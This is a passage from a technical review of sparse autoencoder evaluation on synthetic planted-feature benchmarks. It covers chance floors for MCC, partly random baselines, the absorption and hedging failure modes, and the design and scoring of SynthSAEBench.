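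A random encoder should score about zero, but activation MCC has a chance floor of its own. The correlation between two series of n values is the cosine of the angle between them after subtracting their means. The floor therefore works much as it does for directions, with the number of samples in place of the number of dimensions. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest among m latents is approximately:

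chance floor ≈ √(2 log m / n), using the natural logarithm

The formula does not include the number of planted features, because each feature's best match is chosen from the same m latents and the score is an average over features. The approximation works best when there are many more latents than features, because one-to-one matching then rarely pairs a feature with a latent other than its best match.

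Joshi and colleagues replaced the latents with random numbers that had nothing to do with the features. With as many latents as features and half as many latents as samples, MCC was 0.83. They advise distrusting MCC whenever m/n, the ratio of latents to samples, is above 0.1. But their own formula depends on m and n separately, and the same ratio can give very different floors:

| Latents (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Chance floor |
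|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 410 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The rule works for small encoders. With up to about 100 latents, a ratio of latents to samples above 0.1 means a floor of roughly 0.1 or more. The stress test used at most 200 latents. The rule is far too strict for an encoder with thousands of latents. With 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, the ratio is five times the limit, but the floor is only about 0.05. The rule can also be too lenient. With five latents and 50 samples, the ratio only just reaches the limit, but the floor is 0.25.

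A better rule sets the number of samples directly. To keep the floor below 0.05, n has to be at least 800 × log m, which is about 1,800 samples for ten latents and 6,700 for 4,096. A synthetic benchmark can easily meet this requirement, because it grows slowly with m and the benchmark can generate as many samples as it needs. The problem is more serious for real data with a few hundred labelled examples.

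The score of 0.83 is hard to explain. The theoretical values that Joshi and colleagues list beside their results match the formula for ten latents, so a ratio of 0.5 would mean 20 samples and a floor of 0.48. A more exact calculation for such a small case gives about 0.4. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference between theory and experiment to the small numbers of latents and samples, but those effects seem too small to double the score. The direction of the result is not in doubt, but 0.83 is not a safe estimate of the floor in other experiments. Their other recommendation, to run a random encoder with the same numbers of latents, samples and features and report its score, does not depend on the formula.

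Such a baseline is even more important for sparse features, because the formula assumes that chance correlations are roughly normal. Suppose a feature is active on only 8 of 8,192 inputs, always with strength 1, and the encoder has 4,096 random latents that are just as rare. By chance, about 32 of these latents will share one active input with the feature, and each will have a correlation of about 0.12 with it, while the formula gives 0.05. For rare features, the number of active inputs matters more than the total number of samples.

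Khemakhem and colleagues used a procedure that removes most of the floor. They found the best pairing on one half of the test data and calculated MCC on the other half, so a pair that matched by luck had no advantage in the final score. With 4,096 random latents and 8,192 samples, searching and scoring on the same half would give a floor of about 0.06. Scoring on the other half would lower it to about 0.01, which remains only because the score ignores the sign of each correlation. Splitting the data does not correct for correlation between features, which inflates the score equally on both halves.

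R² stayed close to zero for random encoders at every ratio, because Joshi and colleagues fitted the regression on one part of the data and scored it on another. DCI rose moderately when there were few samples.

### What the hand-built encoders leave out

Joshi and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover discrete features or encoders with random outputs. Omitting discrete features matters for sparse autoencoders, because a planted feature is usually either off or on at a variable strength. The derivation for two correlated features still holds, since it uses only variances and correlations. The DCI and R² results are less certain, because they depend on how well a regression fits the data.

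The test also does not show how often trained encoders fail in these ways. A linear mixture of all features is a useful extreme case, but training with a sparsity penalty might rarely produce one. Joshi and colleagues suggest studying learned encoders next. The encoders in their test also worked directly from the planted activations, so they never had to separate features that overlap in a smaller space, which is the main difficulty in superposition.

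### Testing for dependence instead

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, had already argued that R² and MCC are unsuitable when the hidden variables cause one another. Suppose a₂ = a₁ + e, where e is independent noise, and a latent copies a₁ exactly. Its R² for a₂ is the variance of a₁ divided by the variance of a₂. If a₁ has variance 1 and e has variance 0.1, this is about 0.91, although the latent contains nothing about a₂ beyond what a₁ determines. Yao and colleagues conclude that R² measures whether a variable can be predicted, not whether the encoder has identified it.

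Their example for MCC is overstated. They say that an encoder that mixes two causally related variables would get an MCC of 1. By the formula above, its MCC would only approach 1 as the correlation between the variables approaches 1.

They propose a score called T-MEX, short for test-based measurement exclusivity, which works as follows:

1. Write down a table of which latents should depend on which true variables.
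2. For each latent and each variable, test whether the two are still related once the values of all the other true variables are known.
3. Count the entries where the test result differs from the table.

A score of 0 means complete agreement. The second step fixes the problem with R², because once a₁ is known, a latent that copies a₁ has no remaining association with a₂, however strongly a₁ and a₂ are correlated.

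In a simulation, Yao and colleagues tried to recover one of three hidden variables. They compared a well-trained model, a poorly trained one, and a copy of the well-trained model whose latent they had deliberately mixed with the other two variables. Each result is an average over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations:

| Model | T-MEX | R², intended variable | R², other two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
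| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

R² is misleading here because it can make the deliberately mixed latent look purer than the pure one. The mixed latent has a high R² for the intended variable and a lower R² for the other two than the pure latent does. T-MEX detected both unwanted dependencies in all 50 datasets. It also tracked the error in a practical task, estimating the effect of one variable on another while correcting for the hidden variable. In a second experiment, on videos of ants, models with a T-MEX of 0 gave significantly more accurate estimates of a treatment's effect than models with a T-MEX of 1.

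T-MEX requires the true values of all the relevant variables, which a synthetic benchmark has, and a table of expected dependencies. A sparse autoencoder's latents come in no particular order, so the experimenter would first have to match them with features. T-MEX also requires a statistical test that rarely reports false dependencies or misses real ones.

T-MEX scales poorly. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, it would need 67 million tests, each controlling for the other 16,383 features. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, even a perfect encoder would score about 3.4 million. Yao and colleagues recommend a standard correction for multiple tests, but that makes real dependencies harder to detect. And because each test result is yes or no, a trace of another feature counts as much as a complete merger once there is enough data to detect it.

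Joshi and colleagues included T-MEX in their comparison and found that it did not fully satisfy any of the four properties. Redundant features are a particular problem for it. In the circuit, temperature determines resistance, so even a latent that copies the resistance exactly would show no dependence on it once the temperature is known.

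## Good reconstruction without recovery: the random-baseline study

While Joshi and colleagues built their encoders by formula, Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on planted features in 2026. Most of these SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well from the wrong directions. In the other half of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they measured how far the usual scores fall on language models when part of the SAE stays random.

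### Four architectures on the same data

This benchmark has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features are active per input, independently of each other, with strengths that vary moderately around 1. The team chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension.

In the equal-frequency setting, every feature is active on 0.625% of inputs. In the long-tailed setting, the most common features are active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the data. The four architectures limit activity in different ways:

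- TopK keeps the 20 largest latent activations on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the average is 20 but some inputs get more than others.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.
- Matryoshka, here a variant of BatchTopK, also trains smaller subsets of the latents to reconstruct the data by themselves.

The threshold for recovery was a cosine similarity of 0.8.

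| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequency | Recovered, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | between 7% and 43% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance in the equal-frequency setting, where they recovered 3 features, and 71% in the long-tailed one, where they recovered up to 297. A reader could not infer this difference in recovery from the explained variance alone.

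### How the wrong directions can reconstruct the data

In the long-tailed setting, nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered slightly more mid-frequency features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

Frequent features matter most for reconstruction, because a feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss more than half of the planted features, as TopK did, and lose very little in reconstruction. A plot of recovery against frequency shows this pattern, but a single recovery rate or explained variance does not.

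The equal-frequency result needs a different explanation, because no small group of features accounts for most of the variance in that case. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, almost any dictionary contains directions close to whatever needs reconstructing. To measure this effect, the random baseline uses 3,200 new random directions, unrelated to the planted ones, split into 20 groups of 160. It selects the direction in the first group closest to the data vector and subtracts the vector's projection onto it, then repeats this step on the remainder with each subsequent group.

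The best of 160 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.25 with a given vector, so each step removes about 0.25², or 6%, of the remaining energy. After 20 steps, about 28% is left, so the explained variance is about 0.72 with 20 active latents per input. This is higher than BatchTopK and JumpReLU achieved, even though the dictionary contains none of the planted features.

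An SAE can't search step by step like this, because its encoder chooses all the latents at once, but it can adjust its directions during training. So although the calculation doesn't explain how the trained SAEs reached 0.67, it shows that 0.67 is not evidence of recovery in a space this crowded.

### Was recovery possible?

Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, offers a rough feasibility check. Shi and colleagues explain that if the directions are known and only the activations are missing, sparse optimization can succeed when the number of dimensions is proportional to the number of active features times a logarithmic factor. The usual formula is k ln(N/k), for k active features out of N. With k = 20 and N = 3,200, it gives 20 × ln 160, or about 101, which is close to the benchmark's 100 dimensions.

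The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the method. The standard method looks for the non-negative activations with the smallest sum that reproduce the data. For random directions, a more exact calculation gives a requirement of about 117 dimensions when 20 features are active, while 100 dimensions are enough for about 16. The average input therefore has slightly too many active features for the standard method. In principle, a search through every set of 20 features would still find the right one, because the data contain no noise, but there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ such sets.

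Other tests were much less crowded:

| Test | Active features | Features | Dimensions | k ln(N/k) divided by dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 5 | 512 | 256 | 0.09 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 34 | 16,384 | 768 | 0.27 |
| K-SVD, 2006 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 0.42 |
| Plascencia | at most 8 | 256 | 64 | at most 0.43 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 20 | 3,200 | 100 | 1.01 |

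Korznikov and colleagues copied the ratio of latents to dimensions from practice, but using it with only 100 dimensions made the problem unusually hard. In the second half of the paper, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 2,304-dimensional activations, often with an L0 of 160. The crowding ratio would be 0.43 if the model's features were as numerous and as sparse as those latents, but nobody knows whether they are. Crowding is also not the only cause of failure, since Plascencia's SAEs recovered few features at a crowding ratio of 0.43 or less.

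An SAE's encoder is also more limited than the standard method, since it only computes one weighted sum per latent and then applies a cutoff. Suppose it uses the true directions, and every active feature has strength 1. The projection onto an active feature's direction is then 1 on average, but the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45. The 3,180 inactive features receive the same interference, and about 40 of them will have a projection above 1. Keeping the 20 largest projections would select only about 7 of the 20 active features.

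### What TopK's success settles

TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally frequent, which is remarkable given these obstacles. Learning a direction is easier in one respect than inferring an activation, because training can combine evidence from every input on which the feature was active.

TopK's result shows that the data contained enough information to find the true directions, and that an SAE could find them by minimising reconstruction error. This weakens Korznikov and colleagues' explanation for the failures. They suggest that the objective rewards any sparse code that reconstructs the input, whether or not it uses the true directions. But BatchTopK also minimises reconstruction error, with the same number of latents and the same average L0, and it recovered only 3 features while TopK recovered nearly all of them. The difference must come from how each architecture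 selects its latents and how that affects training. Korznikov and colleagues found TopK's result surprising and guessed that its simpler selection rule is more stable.

TopK's success doesn't show that its latents were active on the right inputs, and by the calculation above, many probably weren't. TopK was also less successful in the long-tailed setting, although it again had the best recovery of the four on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

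A benchmark can help distinguish an impossible task from a poor method by reporting the results of an oracle, a reference method that is given the true dictionary. One oracle infers the activations with the best available sparse solver, to estimate roughly how much any encoder could recover. Another is an SAE with its decoder fixed to the planted directions and its encoder trained as usual. If that SAE explained more than 67% of the variance, ordinary training must have missed a better solution. If it explained less, minimising the error would lead away from the planted features, and longer or more careful training would not help.

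### What theory guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the best possible solution for a simplified SAE. They assume the features are independent, non-negative and equally likely to be active. The SAE has at least as many latents as features, uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, and has no offsets or sparsity penalty. For one result, they also assume that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues.

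Under these assumptions, they show that the planted directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the activations can still be wrong. Their example of "feature shrinking" has three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two features mostly cancel, so the data vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Every direction is right and the reconstruction is exact, but feature 2, originally the most active, now appears weaker than feature 1.

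The "feature vanishing" example uses three directions 120° apart, with activations of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features disappear.

An oracle shows that these failures have different causes. In the shrinking example, the planted activations and the SAE's activations produce exactly the same data, so no encoder could tell them apart. In the vanishing example, subtracting 0.3 from all three activations leaves the data unchanged, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The activations 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore reconstruct the data exactly, and a sparse solver could find them. No encoder could recover the common 0.3, but a better one could have kept feature 2 from vanishing.

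Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together, and only if no two directions have a positive inner product. At most 2D directions in D dimensions can meet the second condition, which means at most 200 in 100 dimensions, far fewer than 3,200. About half of all pairs of random directions also have a positive inner product. So the theorem can't explain TopK's success.

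Omitting the sparsity penalty creates a further problem. If the encoder only sets negative values to zero, an SAE with four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstructs every vector in the plane exactly, whatever the planted directions are. In the vanishing example, the planted directions leave an error, so they are not the best solution once the SAE has four latents. The closed-form result therefore can't hold as stated for this kind of encoder. A limit on the number of active latents, as in TopK, would exclude the four-latent solution, because it usually needs two latents active at once.

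*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* has a more positive result, about a training algorithm rather than the best possible solution. Its data model also has more features than dimensions, with non-negative activations and only a few active features per input. The algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent activates on a small but nonzero fraction of inputs. The paper proves that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers every planted direction if the data follow the model and meet further conditions.

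A practical variant, tested on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, had one of the best trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent features across runs than the methods it was compared with. But the theorem applies only to data generated by the model it assumes, and Marks and colleagues found, using planted features, that consistency is imperfect evidence of recovery.

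### Freezing part of the autoencoder

To test the scores used on language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of partly random SAE:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

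They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of text, with the same settings and data order. The main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with 26 layers. Apart from explained variance, the comparison used three scores:

- **Interpretability.** A language model describes a latent after reading the passages that activate it most. Another then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. The score is its accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.
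- **Sparse probing.** For a concept such as positive sentiment, the test selects the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. It then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- **Causal editing.** The test replaces some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model should place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

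The paper's main comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for a trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
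| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The main comparison uses the best baseline for each score. The frozen decoder did best on probing but poorly on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

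The gaps also depend on the layer. Among JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.81 on one-latent probing, while the baselines scored at most 0.74. The trained SAE's lead over each baseline was statistically significant.

Causal editing was uninformative at that layer and in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. One frozen SAE on Llama had an explained variance of 0 and did no better than guessing on probing, but it still scored 0.485. Close scores in this range mean that the test barely worked for any SAE, trained or not.

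### What the frozen baselines can still learn

The layer-12 results are good evidence that a high score does not mean the decoder directions are right. An SAE can score 0.69 on probing while its decoder directions stay at their random starting values. A paper that uses these scores as evidence of learned features needs to report a baseline's scores too.

The results are much weaker evidence that trained SAEs have failed to find features. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on the latent activations, which the encoder computes. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, and at layer 12 the encoder has about 170 million weights. A latent could therefore track a concept closely even if its decoder direction is unrelated to that concept.

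The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because it can learn a recognisable version of any feature with a large random component added. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within the permitted range of a starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the decoder can't align with meaningful features. But a latent can partly align with a feature while staying within that range. If it starts at a right angle to the feature, it can move to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, while the chance floor for 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.09.

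The team chose the limit of 0.8 because an ordinary SAE's decoder directions had moved little by the time explained variance levelled off. After 10% of training, explained variance was 0.82, against 0.86 at the end, and many directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting points. The team took this as a sign of "lazy training", in which an SAE improves its reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions.

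Later work suggests that the directions do change, but more slowly than the reconstruction error. An SAE whose directions seem to have barely moved early in training may therefore just need more training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries from different runs were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

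### Replies and later controls

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) repeated the comparison using an ablation score, which measures the effect of removing latents. Trained dictionaries scored 2.1 times as high as untrained ones, but only 1.19 times as high as soft-frozen ones, and that smaller advantage varied with how tightly the decoder was constrained. So most of the benefit of training came from the encoder. In unconstrained SAEs, the median cosine between a decoder direction and its starting point was 0.23, which contradicts the lazy-training account for those SAEs. In soft-frozen SAEs it was 0.80, so the typical direction had moved about as far as the limit allowed.

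In their survey, Shi and colleagues accept that frozen dictionaries come close to trained ones on several scores, but note that the frozen ones do worse at sparse control, which means editing a few latents to produce a specific change in a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) also found an advantage for training when it used latents to find matching items, such as equivalent statements in formal mathematics. A trained SAE was significantly better than a random encoder of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random encoder did worse than the raw activations in all 17.

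Steering gave a less favourable result in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), which tried to change a model's choices in bargaining games by adding decoder directions to its activations. The study compared the learned directions with direct changes to the model's output scores and with directions selected in the same way from eight random dictionaries. The best learned intervention beat the strongest of these controls by only 2.4% of the improvement an oracle could achieve, short of the 5% the researchers had required in advance.

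Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained transformers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise found high interpretability scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but retraining the SAE from a different random initialisation did not produce the same latents. In that case, comparing runs revealed a problem that was not visible in the interpretability score.

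Some scores do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on images in which people had labelled the concepts. Scores based on matching latents to these labels were much lower without training, while an existing monosemanticity score that does not use the labels hardly changed.

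A later revision of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen baselines alongside any new architecture, with several random seeds where possible. It also recommends interpreting the gap between the new architecture and the baselines separately for each score, instead of giving a single pass or fail.

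## SynthSAEBench: 16,384 planted features with correlation and hierarchy

Papers on new sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs often include a test on planted features, but each team builds its own, sometimes with fewer than ten features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench as a large, shared test. Some of its features tend to occur together, and many occur only when a more general feature does, whereas the features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are active independently of one another. Small experiments had already shown that correlation and hierarchy can each make SAEs learn the wrong directions.

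### Absorption

The feature "starts with S" is active whenever the feature for the word "short" is. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs often use one latent for such a pair instead of two, which they call absorption. The latent for "short" supplies both features' contributions, and the latent for "starts with S" stays off.

They reproduced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always with strength 1. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The team then made feature 1 active only when feature 0 was, without changing how often either occurred. Latent 1 now pointed along f₀ + f₁ instead of f₁:

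| Input | Correct SAE | Learned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 without feature 1 (20% of inputs) | Latent 0 at 1 | Latent 0 at 1 |
| Features 0 and 1 (5% of inputs) | Latents 0 and 1, each at 1 | Latent 1 at 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs exactly. But when both features are present, the learned SAE uses one active latent instead of two, and its activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2. An L1 penalty favors the smaller sum, and a limit on active latents favors using fewer, so longer training would not correct the error.

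Latent 0 has exactly the right direction but misses a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 0. Latent 1 detects feature 1 perfectly, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with f₁. A benchmark therefore has to score both directions and activations to catch both errors.

The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

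*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a theorem for hierarchical features which implies that sufficiently large SAEs recover general and specific features together. However, the SAE in the toy experiment had a latent for every feature and still merged two of them, so having as many latents as features is not enough in practice.

Sparsity can also favour merged features when there is no hierarchy. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, with one feature from each set in every input. A small network compressed the inputs to two dimensions, and SAEs trained on the result mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four features. Some runs found the true features, but other runs with the same settings learned combinations and reached a lower loss. Recovery was unreliable even when 75%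 of inputs contained a single feature.

This example is unusual because it has as many combinations as features. Two sets of ten would have 20 features but 100 combinations. According to the post, SAEs should find the true features when the sets are large.

### Hedging

A different error occurs when an SAE has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The latent should represent only one feature, but if the two are correlated, mixing in some of the other can reduce the reconstruction error. The paper calls this hedging.

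One of their examples is simple enough to solve by hand. Feature 1 is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10%. Both have strength 1, and feature 2 never occurs alone. The latent's direction has length 1 and lies at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂:

d = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

The same vector serves as encoder and decoder, so the latent's activation is the input's projection onto d. The squared error is the input's squared length minus the squared projection:

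- For feature 1 alone, the error is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ.
- For both features, it is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ.

The average error over all inputs is 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ), which gives:

| Angle from f₁ | Cosine with f₁ | Cosine with f₂ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the true direction) | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 17° (the minimum) | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.070 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.150 |

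The true direction has a 43% higher error than the best direction. For small angles, tilting adds error in proportion to the square of the angle and removes error in proportion to the angle itself. Some tilt therefore always reduces the total error if the two features ever occur together and feature 2 never occurs alone. An optimiser that started at exactly f₁ would move away from it, so the problem is in the objective.

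If the two frequencies are swapped, so that feature 1 appears alone on 10% of inputs and with feature 2 on 30%, the best angle is 40°. The latent's cosine with f₁ is then 0.76, so feature 1 would count as missing under a threshold of 0.8.

A sparsity penalty does little to prevent the tilt, because the latent is active on the same 40% of inputs whether or not it tilts. The tilted latent therefore still detects feature 1 perfectly, so hedging can lower a score for directions without affecting a score for detection.

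When feature 2 could also occur alone but was still more likely when feature 1 was present, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented hedging. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2, and the penalty made no difference. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in each of these cases.

The two errors respond to width in opposite ways:

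| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Features affected | A general feature and a specific one that implies it | Any correlated features |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reduce squared error |
| With a wider SAE | Gets worse | Gets better |

### The wrong L0

An SAE can have enough latents but be allowed too few active ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0.

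A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88, because it had to leave out more than half of the active features on an average input. The trained SAE had a lower error because it mixed correlated features into each latent.

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0. In this test, such a plot would lead them to reject the correct SAE at any L0 below 11. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many latents were still correct, whereas setting it too low damaged every latent.

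### How the benchmark generates its data

SynthSAEBench combines these difficulties in a single dataset. The procedure is:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, then adjust them slightly to reduce their overlap. A typical feature still has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
2. Give each feature a target frequency. These range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, with a long tail of rare features.
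3. For each input, draw a normally distributed number for every feature, with slight correlations between the numbers. Switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold set by its frequency. For a frequency of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.
4. Give each active feature a random strength, averaging 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
5. Apply the hierarchy, which places 10,880 features in 128 trees. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Switch off any feature whose parent is off, and if several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
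6. Scale each child's strength with its parent's, so that a parent 20% stronger than usual makes its child 20% stronger too.
7. Add up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, and add a small constant vector.

Step 5 would make children active less often than intended, so the generator raises their activation probabilities in step 3. If a child should be active on 2% of inputs and its parent is active on 10%, the child needs a 20% chance of being on, plus an allowance for cases where a sibling is selected instead.

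The correlations in step 3 are weak. They come from 25 shared factors with random weights of typical size 0.1, so two features' numbers have a typical correlation of √25 × 0.1² = 0.05, positive or negative. The trees create much stronger dependence.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents. The generator assigns the most frequent features to the trees, from the roots down, so the 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees, and the 5,504 features outside the trees are all among the rarest. The top 4,096 account for about 25 of the 34 features active on an average input.

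### What the scores measure

Decoder MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity over the matched pairs of latents and features:

decoder MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × Σ over pairs |cos(latent direction, feature direction)|

L is the number of latents and N is the number of features. With 4,096 latents, the average covers only 4,096 pairs, so an SAE could score a perfect 1 while missing 12,288 of the 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) built such an SAE as a reference, using the first 4,096 planted directions and their true activations.

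The benchmark's documentation describes a score of 1 as perfect recovery of all features, which is true only if the SAE has at least as many latents as features. Dividing by the number of features, N, instead would give Chanin's reference SAE a score of 0.25. MCC also doesn't depend on which features the SAE finds, so the 4,096 rarest would score as well as the 4,096 most common, though they would be far less useful for describing a typical input.

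Uniqueness falls when several latents share the same closest feature, so it reveals duplicates but not missing features.

The third group of scores treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to it in direction:

- Precision is the share of inputs with the latent active on which the feature is also active.
- Recall is the share of inputs with the feature active on which the latent is also active.
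- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the absorption example, latent 0 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. Any activation above zero counts as a detection, so F1 does not measure whether the latent tracks the feature's strength.

The benchmark reports the average F1 over latents. This average leaves out features that have no matching latent, and counts a feature once for each latent that matches it. If all 4,096 latents perfectly matched the same feature, the average F1 would be 1, while uniqueness would be 1/4,096.

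The average also gives every latent equal weight, however often its feature occurs. The 128 roots are the most common features in the data but make up only 3% of the top 4,096. If the latents for all the roots had an F1 of 0 and the rest were perfect, the average would still be 0.97. Absorption particularly damages the latents for general features, so plotting F1 by level of the hierarchy would be more informative.

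### Results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures on 200 million samples each, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds per setting. The main columns below are for an L0 of 25, about the true L0 of the 4,096 most frequent features:

| Architecture | F1 | Decoder MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance | F1 at L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
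| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.01 for every score, so even small differences between architectures are reliable on this dataset.

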